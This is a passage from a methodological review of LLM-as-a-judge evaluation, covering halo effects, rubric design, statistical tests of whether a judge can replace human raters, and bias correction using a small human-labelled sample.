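The criteria also overlapped as written. The definitions of correctness and conciseness both contained a note to the judge that short answers typically score higher, and correctness included following instructions about style.

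### Why the leaderboard looks clean

Arena-Hard-Auto converts verdicts into wins and losses, counting "much better" three times as much as "better", and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them. When Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression on the resulting Elo-style ratings, the linear equation explained 99.8% of the variance and the longer one explained 100%. They argue that the conversion forces the verdicts into a consistent order, which hides their uncertainty.

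Averaging alone could produce nearly the same result. Suppose that 10% of the variance in single verdicts comes from differences between chatbots, which the criteria capture fully. Another 20% varies from question to question and is also captured by the criteria, and the remaining 70% is unrelated to them. The regression then explains 30% of the variance in single verdicts. Averaging over 500 questions shrinks the unrelated part from 70% to 0.14% of the original variance, so the regression explains about 99% of the variance in the averages.

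Each set had only 10 to 12 chatbots, which also inflates these figures. If each chatbot is one data point, as appears to be the case, five criteria with random scores would explain about half of the variance on average. The longer equation has 21 coefficients, so it can fit any 12 points perfectly.

Averaging also makes another of the paper's results look stronger than it is. Correctness, completeness and style reached a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.90 or more, which Feuer and colleagues describe as excellent consistency. Alpha measures how far the questions agree about which chatbots are better, and it rises with the number of questions. With 500 questions, an average correlation of only about 0.02 between pairs of questions is enough to produce an alpha of 0.90.

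A stable leaderboard with narrow error bars doesn't show that the judge applied the stated criteria to each answer. A company that wants to know why its chatbot lost has to look at the verdicts behind the ratings.

### Collapsed criteria and ignored criteria

A judge can have either of the problems that Feuer and colleagues describe without the other. If it gives each response the same score on all five criteria and bases its verdict on that score, the criteria have collapsed completely, but the regression still explains 100% of the verdicts. The correlation table shows no collapse for a judge that gives distinct, accurate scores but picks the winner by length, even though the regression fails to explain its verdicts.

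In the Arena-Hard-Auto study, the judges scored conciseness more separately from the other criteria, but it had little influence on their overall verdicts.

When judges ignore the criteria in their overall score, the researcher can calculate that score from the separate scores with a published formula. The overall score then always follows the criteria, but the judge can no longer adapt the weights to the question. A formula doesn't help when the criteria have collapsed into one, because any weighted average of five identical scores is the same score.

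### Whether people do the same

Psychologists have documented the halo effect in human raters since at least 1920. A rater who likes an essay overall may give it higher marks for grammar than the grammar deserves. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) compared this tendency in LLM judges and trained people, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data.

Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies each. The essays were written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Eleven of the judges also scored 1,400 English school essays that two trained raters had already marked. The judges scored every essay at least three times.

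A correlation between criteria can't identify a halo effect, because good writers tend to do well on everything. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. The prediction errors show where a judge was more generous or harsher than expected. If a judge is unexpectedly generous to an essay on all criteria, these errors correlate across criteria. Sunkavalli measures the halo effect as the average of these correlations.

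In the planned comparison, the judges had an average halo of 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, against 0.15 for human raters on two sets of the English ones. The difference just exceeded the required margin of 0.10. But the essays, languages and criteria all differed, so Sunkavalli had 11 judges score the two English sets on the same traits as the human raters. This reversed the result:

| Halo | English set 7 | English set 8 |
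|---|---|---|
| Judges, lowest to highest | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.58 |
| Judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| The two trained raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, no judge had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Sunkavalli still calls the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan. The human figures also depend heavily on whether the statistical model includes the judges. The same raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when it included only people, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges.

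The method probably exaggerates human halo in the second comparison. With 11 judges and two people in the model, the estimated quality of an essay mostly reflects the judges' opinion. A person who values something the judges overlook will seem unexpectedly generous on every trait. In the model with only two people, each person's impression strongly influences the quality estimate, which understates halo.

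The plain correlations can't separate halo from real differences in quality, but they show that people's scores overlap too. On the Portuguese essays, the average correlation between criteria was 0.64 for the human scores and between 0.48 and 0.79 for the judges. If every pair had the average correlation, five criteria would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones in the human scores and between 1.4 and 2.6 in the judges'. Overlap as strong as Feuer's also occurs in human ratings of chatbots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in HelpSteer2, a public set of chatbot answers with human ratings.

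### Changing one property at a time

Scores on separate criteria can overlap simply because good answers are good in most respects. A model that gets the facts right also tends to explain them clearly and leave less out. Even a perfect judge would then give correlated scores, and no correlation table could distinguish it from a judge whose overall impression of an answer strongly influences every score (the halo effect).

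An experiment can test whether the judge is creating some of the correlation between accuracy and clarity scores. Suppose a correct answer about a kettle is "You can return it within 30 days for a refund". Changing 30 to 90 should lower the accuracy score and leave the clarity score the same. Scrambling the original sentence so that it is hard to follow but still correct should lower only the clarity score. If both scores fall after either edit, the judge is creating at least part of the correlation.

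Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, ran a large test of this kind on one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They measured two rates:

- **Invariance** is the share of harmless edits, such as changes of format or word order, after which the verdict stays the same.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

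Invariance and sensitivity are both necessary, since a judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Some of the meaningful edits widened a claim, for example from one region to all regions, and others made a claim more certain, such as by deleting "may". Three people checked every edit without knowing which sentence was the original, and the researchers kept only the edits that at least two of them read as intended.

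Each judge graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged. At these cut-offs, the seven judges averaged 0.945 for invariance but only 0.319 for sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 0.093. The judges detected 38% of the edits that widened a claim, 26% of those that made it more certain, and 21% of those that deleted a hedge, which was the hardest change to detect.

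A strong halo effect would produce these low rates, because a general impression of a sentence hardly changes when one word disappears. But the rates don't prove there was one, because the study used only one criterion and so could not show whether other scores moved as well. All seven judges were also small or inexpensive models.

Making edits that change only one thing is also difficult. In an early batch, the model that wrote the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known". In 31 of 46 cases, most of the human checkers decided that this changed the claim, because the phrase asserts something new. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 5 of 46. Even then, the checkers disagreed about whether longer wording was harmless, so the researchers excluded the two kinds of harmless edit that add length from the final results.

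*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model makes the smallest edit that flips an answer's result on one yes-or-no criterion, and a judge then marks the edited answer on other criteria too. If the mark on another criterion also changes, either both criteria depend on the same property or the judge is showing a halo effect, where its view of one quality influences its marks on others. A person has to read the edited answer to tell which.

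### How far surface form goes

If people's votes follow visible features such as length and formatting, a judge can agree with them without assessing accuracy or completeness. To measure how much agreement such features can produce, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on length, punctuation, formatting, short character sequences and counts of hedging words, then tested them on pairs of answers not used in training. On MT-bench, these predictors matched the human rater's choice 67.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

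GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties is 35 points above chance, but only 18 points above the score of about 67% achieved using surface form. Always picking the longer answer achieved a similar score, 65%, on Chatbot Arena votes.

The 67.4% doesn't show that people voted on surface form, because MT-bench has only six chatbots, which differ greatly in quality and have recognizable styles. A predictor that learns what LLaMA-13B's answers look like can predict that they will lose without knowing why people disliked them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people prefer certain features or whether those features merely accompany better answers.

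Benchmark designers can make surface form less informative. RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers in three different styles, and the same kind of predictor was right only 54.7% of the time. RewardBench limits the length of preferred answers to remove the advantage of length, but this made the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs.

### One criterion at a time or all together

When a judge writes all its scores in one reply, earlier scores can influence later ones, so separate requests are an obvious remedy for halo. Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive judges on 125 essays. Scoring each competency in its own request reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved.

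Less halo doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to people's. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) the same 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion, from nine sets of human ratings. The judges worked through them once with separate requests and once with all the criteria for an answer together. This gave 27 comparisons:

- In 16, accuracy differed by less than five points with reasonable confidence.
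- In 7, the result was inconclusive.
- In 2, judging the criteria together was clearly better. Luna and Gemini each gained about six points on essays by English learners.
- In 2, judging them separately was clearly better. Luna gained 5.3 points on answers to long-form questions, and Gemini gained 4.5 on HelpSteer2.

Two methods with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts. Switching between them changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. More than half of these changes were probably noise, since repeating identical requests on a sample changed 14%, 7% and 12% of verdicts, respectively.

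*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a verdict can depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. On medical conversations from HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of criteria when the other criteria in the prompt changed, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of conversations. With nine criteria per conversation, 89% agreement on each would produce a complete match about 35% of the time even if the changes were unrelated. Random variation did not cause the changes, because the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated a test.

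Rao and Callison-Burch needed 4.9 times as many requests to score each criterion separately, but the total cost was only 1.2 to 1.8 times as high, largely because a judge has to reason about every criterion either way. The extra cost is reasonable if a developer wants to know which quality to improve. Separate scoring is less useful for ranking chatbots, since Feuer and colleagues found that it changed the absolute scores considerably but largely preserved the ranking.

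### Detailed rubrics and merged criteria

Another possible remedy is defining each criterion more precisely. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight datasets with 34 criteria. The generic prompt asked only for a quality score from 1 to 5. The next prompt named the criterion, and the full rubric also defined it and described every score. The table gives the average Pearson correlation with human ratings.

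| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

According to the paper's summary, more detailed instructions raised the correlation by at most 4% overall, though some smaller judges gained more. For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion helped, but describing the scores added almost nothing.

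The generic column is also evidence of overlap. The generic prompt did not name the criterion people had rated, yet GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with their ratings was 88% as high as under the full rubric. A general impression evidently accounts for most of what a judge can predict about people's ratings on separate criteria.

Rubrics helped more when the criteria were unusual. On a set of generated stories, the average correlation across judges rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric. On Topical-Chat, where the criteria are broad qualities such as how engaging a reply is, it rose only from 0.421 to 0.426.

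These judges are old, but later work also suggests that finer scales have limits. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that scores on Topical-Chat were slightly more reliable on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, but that a seven-point scale gave no consistent further gain. Detailed prompts made the scores more consistent. Neither result shows that the scores moved closer to human ratings.

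When two criteria remain highly correlated after a correction for noise, and editing one property of an answer changes both scores, reporting them separately gives a false impression of detail. The researcher can merge or rewrite the criteria. A criterion that can disqualify an answer should stay separate even if its scores usually follow the others. Safety is the clearest example, because its purpose is to identify the rare answer that is unsafe but otherwise excellent.

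Separate scoring can still be useful when only the combined score matters. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), judges graded search results on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, and these grades were combined into one relevance label. The resulting ranking of search systems had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the ranking based on human judgments, the highest in the competition. The paper's explanation is that the criteria complement each other. Averaging several noisy scores may also have helped, which works even when the criteria overlap.

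### Yes-or-no checks for each prompt

When a criterion is as broad as "accuracy", the judge has to decide what counts, so a general impression of the response can easily affect the score. An alternative is to write a checklist for every prompt. For a question about pain relief, Skalnes and colleagues contrast a general requirement to include all relevant clinical facts with a check that the answer gives the paracetamol dose for a person who weighs 50 kg. A judge must know all the relevant facts to apply the general requirement, whereas the check specifies what to look for.

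Recent papers agree on the main rules for writing such checks. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires each item to be clear, measurable and independent of the others, and to test only one thing. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends splitting most checks that contain "and". It also recommends including the correct answer, so that "names the capital of Canada" becomes "says that the capital of Canada is Ottawa". These rules make the items independent as written, but the results on HealthBench show that one item may still affect how a judge scores another when they are presented together.

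The main drawback is the work, since experts have to write new checks for every prompt. Skalnes and colleagues tested whether language models could write them instead. They took 105 HealthBench questions with checklists written by experts, and had Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Claude Opus 5 write their own. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions, then edited its answers to pass every check on a generated list. Gemini 3.8 Flash marked the answers against the experts' list before and after, and the researchers calculated

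improvement = (expert checks passed after − expert checks passed before) / expert checks failed before

If an answer failed four expert checks and the edit fixed one without causing new failures, the improvement is 0.25. Passing all of Qwen's checks produced no improvement on the experts' checks, and passing all of Opus 5's produced a small one. But when GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail the generated checks, the answers also failed many more of the experts' checks.

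More conventional comparisons had missed this difference. All three generators had middling results on measures of how similar the two lists were in meaning and how closely their scores correlated. The edits show that generated checks can reveal when a chatbot's answers get worse, but training a chatbot to pass them may improve its answers little by the experts' standards. The edits themselves may cause part of this asymmetry. Rewriting an answer to fail every item on a list probably removes much of its useful content, including content that the experts' checks require, while rewriting it to pass the list adds only what the list mentions.

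## Statistical tests of whether a judge can stand in for a human rater

The usual argument for replacing human raters with an LLM judge is that the judge agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. This argument requires the two agreement figures to measure the same thing, and in published comparisons they often don't.

### One person or the average of several

Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.50 with the average of three human raters, while any two raters correlate at 0.40. The judge seems to be ahead. But averaging removes some of the raters' noise, so almost any scorer will correlate better with an average than with one person. If every pair of raters correlates at r, one rater's correlation with the average of k others is

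r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Two raters correlate at 0.40 | One rater's correlation with the others |
|---|---|
| One other rater | 0.40 |
| Average of two others | 0.48 |
| Average of three others | 0.52 |
| Average of ten others | 0.59 |

A fourth human rater would correlate at 0.52 with the average of the three raters, so a judge that correlates with it at 0.50 is no better than a person.

The opposite mistake is to compare the judge with a rater whose scores are part of the average. Each of three such raters correlates at 0.77 with the average of all three, because a third of that average is that rater's own scores. A judge exactly as good as a person would correlate at only 0.52 and look much worse.

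Like-for-like comparisons can mislead too. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions about executive decisions in Europe. Two experts then assessed each answer from six chatbots, using a ranking, scores on five criteria and a checklist. DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as an LLM judge, assessed the answers in the same three ways. The figures are Kendall's τ.

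| | Ranking | Scores | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Judge and one expert | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Judge and the experts' average | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

On the rankings, the judge leads by 0.13 in the fair comparison, which is between the first two rows. Comparing the last row with the first gives a lead of 0.20.

Arnal and colleagues consider even this lead an artefact of the judge exaggerating the differences between chatbots. The judge's average scores ranged from 2.72 for the weakest chatbot to 4.54 for the strongest, while the experts' ranged from 3.04 to 4.14. But stretching the scores can't raise τ by itself, since τ depends only on their order. The lead more likely arose because the judge put the chatbots in nearly the same order on every question, while the experts' order varied.

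A scorer that ranked the six chatbots by the experts' average ranks (2.13, 2.85, 3.24, 3.73, 4.18 and 4.87) every time, without reading any answers, would have an average Spearman correlation of 0.52 with the individual experts. For six items, that corresponds to a τ of a little over 0.4, which is higher than the experts' agreement with each other and not far below the judge's 0.47. The judge may therefore have been good at telling which chatbots are generally better but only modestly good at assessing particular answers. The study tested one judge, so others may behave differently.

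### The alternative annotator test

The screen in *Judge's Verdict* compared a judge's average kappa with the raters' own. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also use the raters as the standard, but compare the judge with each of them separately and add a significance test. The procedure needs at least three raters and has five steps:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the omitted rater. For numerical scores, use the typical distance from the remaining raters instead.
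2. Calculate ρ_J, the share of items on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the omitted rater did, and ρ_H, the share on which the rater matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_J is significantly greater than ρ_H − ε. The margin ε is a handicap in the judge's favour, which reflects its lower cost. The statistic is t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n), where d̄ is ρ_H − ρ_J, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items.
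4. Repeat this for every rater, then apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false wins when a researcher runs several related tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of raters against whom the judge succeeded. A judge with a winning rate of at least 0.5 passes.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for expert raters, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

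Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each choose the better answer in 100 pairs, with no ties, and a judge does the same.

| Verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three people and the judge agree | 60 |
| All three people agree and the judge disagrees | 10 |
| Ana is outvoted and the judge sides with the majority | 5 |
| Ben is outvoted and the judge sides with the majority | 8 |
| Cleo is outvoted and the judge sides with the majority | 12 |
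| One person is outvoted and the judge sides with that person | 5 |

Two people agree on 80% of these verdicts on average, and the judge and a person agree on 78%.

When Ana is outvoted and the judge sides with the majority, the judge beats Ana on that pair because it matches both Ben and Cleo, while she matches neither. It ties with Ben and Cleo, who gave the same verdict. When the judge disagrees with all three people, it loses to each of them. In the last row, it ties with everyone. For example, if Ben is in the majority, leaving him out leaves two people who disagree, and he and the judge each match one of them.

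| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at least as close to the others (ρ_J) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Person at least as close to the others (ρ_H) | 95% | 92% | 88% |
| Judge's shortfall | 5 points | 2 points | −2 points |
| p-value with a margin of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| p-value with a margin of 0.2 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

For Ben, s is 0.426, so with the 0.1 margin for crowd workers, t is (0.02 − 0.10) / 0.0426, or −1.88. Without the correction, the judge would beat Ben and Cleo at the 0.05 level and pass. With three tests, the corrected thresholds are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. Only Cleo's p-value is low enough, so the winning rate is 1/3 and the judge fails. With the 0.2 margin for experts, the judge beats all three people and passes.

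The margin matters as much in real data. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every judge failed when it was below 0.05 and nearly every judge passed when it was above 0.3. They argue that a larger margin is reasonable for experts because experts cost more and are more reliable. But a margin of 0.2 is generous when experts agree closely. If three experts gave identical verdicts on all 100 pairs and a judge contradicted them on 12, the judge would still pass. Researchers can choose a smaller margin if such errors would have serious consequences.

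### Ten datasets and six models

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. The two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, could not be used for the last two tests in the table, which involve images. The prompts contained no examples.

| Dataset and task | Raters | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX: how two words are related | Crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o |
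| LGBTeen: chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 0.2 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| MT-bench: the better of two conversations | Experts | 0.2 | None |
| Framing: how articles present climate change | Skilled | 0.15 | All except Mistral |
| CEBaB-A: opinions in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.1 | All except Mistral |
| SummEval: quality of news summaries | Experts | 0.2 | None |
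| 10k Prompts: quality of prompts | Skilled | 0.15 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini |
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.1 | All six |
| Lesion: features of skin lesions | Skilled | 0.15 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini |
| KiloGram: descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.1 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |

The judges passed 25 of the 56 tests. No judge passed on MT-bench, even though GPT-4o matched the majority verdict slightly more often (68% of the time) than two people agreed with each other (66%).

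A judge can fail the test simply because there are too few items to show that it is good enough, so the MT-bench failures don't prove that the judges were worse than the raters. Each rater had labelled only 82 items on average, and each item had about two raters, so leaving one rater out usually left a single person to compare with. With that much noise, a judge could pass with a 20-point margin only if its observed shortfall was about five points or less.

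SummEval shows how unbalanced labels can distort the test. On factual consistency, human raters gave a 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral also gave mostly 5s and passed on this criterion, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated with human scores at only 0.12. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. A judge that gives almost every summary the top score can therefore pass without recognizing the few bad ones. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight and testing each criterion separately. Most models passed on coherence and relevance when these were tested separately. Adding four sample ratings to the prompt also helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini then had average winning rates above 0.5 on samples of 100 SummEval items. Asking the judge to reason step by step lowered performance in 45% of cases.

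### When raters label different items

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with one person at a time, so each person needs to label at least 30 items, preferably 50 to 100, that others have also labelled. Crowd workers often label only a few, and many public datasets don't record who gave which label. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for such data. Its co-authors include the three designers of the original test.

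AltRA-Test compares panels and needs no information about who gave each label:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement, of the same size as the original set.
2. For each sampled item, draw three of its human labels at random. Copy this panel and replace one of the three labels with the judge's.
3. Calculate the agreement within the human panels, R_h, and within the mixed panels, R_m, usually as Krippendorff's alpha.
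4. Add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − R_h) to the difference R_m − R_h.
5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The margin, which is how far the panel's agreement is allowed to fall when a judge replaces one person, shrinks as human agreement rises. It is 0.06 when people agree at 0.40 and 0.02 when they agree at 0.80. When experts always agree, the margin is zero, so the judge that contradicted them on 12 of 100 pairs would fail.

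The margin allows a larger drop in the judge's agreement with people than in the mixed panel's overall agreement, because one of the panel's three pairs is still two people. Let h be the agreement between two people and a the agreement between the judge and a person. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, the mixed panel's agreement is roughly (h + 2a) / 3, and the margin lets a fall below h by 0.15 × (1 − h).

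| Agreement between two people | Lowest acceptable agreement between judge and person |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.13 | 0 |

The last row means that a judge guessing at random could qualify. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random judge began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Even at 0.2, the rule would accept a judge that agrees very little with people, though in a small sample the uncertainty would usually make such a judge fail. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs had human agreement below 0.2.

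### Why about 100 items often suffice

Both panels share the same items and two human labels. An unusually difficult item lowers agreement in both panels, and much of this effect cancels out when one panel's agreement is subtracted from the other's, so the difference depends mainly on the replaced label. AltRA-Test also combines the evidence from all raters into one result, while the older test divides it among them.

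Omar and colleagues measured how often the test was wrong by simulating raters and judges whose error rates they controlled. The test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of the judges that were less accurate, regardless of the number of items. When both tests wrongly accepted judges at the same rate, this one accepted more of the good judges than the alternative annotator test did.

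These comparisons used data in which every rater labelled every item, because the older test requires it. In further tests, AltRA-Test's error rates hardly changed as the number of items each rater labelled varied from one to all of them. This is as expected, since the calculation doesn't use the raters' identities. Tasks with only two possible labels, or few labels per item, need more items.

On real data, the judges that passed with 300 items needed a median of only 111. This median excludes any judge that would have needed more than 300, so 100 items is a reasonable starting point but may not be enough.

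The real data covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With step-by-step reasoning, judges passed 71 of 201 tests (35%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one style of prompt, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same as the much smaller Gemma 3 12B. Results depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion or loneliness. On SummEval, every model from 2024 had failed without sample ratings. Putting Gemini 3.1 Pro on the panel raised agreement there from 0.60 to 0.65, but putting GPT-5.6 Terra on it instead lowered agreement to 0.54.

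### Resembling the raters and being right

Both tests reward a judge for agreeing with the human raters, whether or not the raters are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority verdict. If none of three raters knows that rice left out overnight is dangerous, a judge that spots the danger scores lower than all three.

An answer key can reveal such errors, but preferences between chatbot answers rarely have one. CIFAR-10H, a set of labelled photographs, does have a key, and its human raters are right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues found that AltRA-Test accepted 8 of the 9 combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works when human raters are mostly right.

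A judge can also agree with people on most items and still miss rare problems. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as quality checkers for BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be grammatical and the other not. The checkers matched the majority of a separate group of people on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did (93.4%). But a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs, although 5.5% were faulty. Six of the seven checkers also did worse than a single person on F1, a score that combines the share of faulty pairs a checker finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Because so few pairs were faulty, a checker that never flagged any would have agreed with the majority about as often. Testing whether a judge can catch dangerous advice therefore requires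 a sample with plenty of dangerous advice.

Passing the test also qualifies the judge to replace one rater, but researchers often use it to replace all of them. In AltRA-Test, every panel still includes two people. If the judge then scores 10,000 answers alone, the result resembles one person scoring them all, with that person's peculiarities affecting every score. In a study with many human raters, individual peculiarities partly cancel out.

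A judge that passes both tests can still rank two chatbots wrongly if its errors consistently favour one of them. Neither test detects this bias, because neither accounts for which chatbot wrote each answer.

### How far a pass carries over

A test result applies only to the kind of answers tested. On the skin-lesion images, all four models passed on colour but struggled with shape, so a researcher who tested only colour would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Answers from stronger chatbots differ less in quality, which lowers correlations through range restriction, and may contain errors that the judge can't detect. A judge that passed on last year's chatbots therefore needs a new test on answers from current ones.

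A score can change simply because a different model is judging the same answers, as Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, which examines four datasets. Sunkavalli warns that providers change or withdraw model versions without notice, so developers don't always choose when the judge changes. Anyone reporting that a judge passed the test should name the exact model version and prompt, and should repeat the test for each new version.

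Testing many judges against the same human labels makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the alternative annotator test to the grading of student answers, trying about 56 combinations of model and prompt on each of 103 grading criteria. Only 2,423 of the 5,787 attempts (42%) passed, but 90 of the criteria had at least one pass. If 56 combinations all deserved to fail and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 94% of the time. The study's attempts shared data and models, so the risk was lower, and with 42% passing overall, most of the 90 successes are probably genuine. The test corrects for the use of several raters but not for the use of several judges. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the judge on one set of items and testing it on another.

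The same caution applies to AltRA-Test's results. The share of passes rises from 35% to 47% when a judge can pass with any one of up to five prompting methods.

A judge may also fail a test because the rating instructions are unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that models and trained coders had trouble with the same texts, and that clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both the coders and the more capable models. When a judge fails and the raters often disagree, rewriting the instructions and collecting new labels may help more than changing the judge.

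### Reliability statistics that need no human labels

Collecting several human labels for 100 items is expensive, so researchers have borrowed statistics from educational testing that can be computed from the judge's verdicts alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these statistics mainly describe the answers and the checklist.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and Zhu chose which ones to include in each answer, so the correct verdicts were known exactly. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each claim was present. It returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

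The first statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Its value is close to what the earlier formula for the reliability of several raters' average gives when checklist items take the place of raters. For ten items with an average correlation of 0.098, that formula gives 0.52. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The 0.52 therefore can't be read as the judge's reliability, because a perfect judge would score about the same.

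The values are nearly identical partly by coincidence. Random errors at the judge's rate would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised it again. The choice of answers affects KR-20 much more. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers differ more in quality.

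The other two statistics look like estimates of how often the judge correctly passes or fails an answer. The dependability index divides the answers' average squared distance from the pass mark by that same quantity plus measurement error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten claims as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often their pass-or-fail result matches the larger set's.

| Claims needed to pass | Judge's actual accuracy | Dependability index: judge | Dependability index: correct verdicts | Livingston–Lewis: judge | Livingston–Lewis: correct verdicts |
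|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A perfect judge would have an accuracy of 1 in every row, but both statistics are well below 1 for the correct verdicts. At the two lower pass marks, both are higher for the judge than for a perfect one. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is still useful for estimating whether an answer would keep its result under a different checklist, but that measures the checklist, not the judge.

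Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on correct verdicts, to show what a perfect judge would score, and reporting how often the judge makes each kind of error. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the absent claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it would pass too many answers. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could rewrite those items first.

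## Correcting a judge with a small sample of human labels

A judge that fails the alternative annotator test can still save human work if people score some of the answers too. The judge scores thousands of answers, people score a few hundred, and the researcher uses the answers both have scored to estimate how far off the judge's average is. Han and Kim found that more verdicts from the judge reduce noise but leave the bias in place, so they can't replace the human scores.

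### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. Applied to a judge, it has three steps:

1. Average the judge's scores over a large set of N answers that people have not scored.
2. Take a random sample of n answers that both have scored, and average the judge's score minus the human score. This estimates judge bias.
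3. Subtract the second average from the first.
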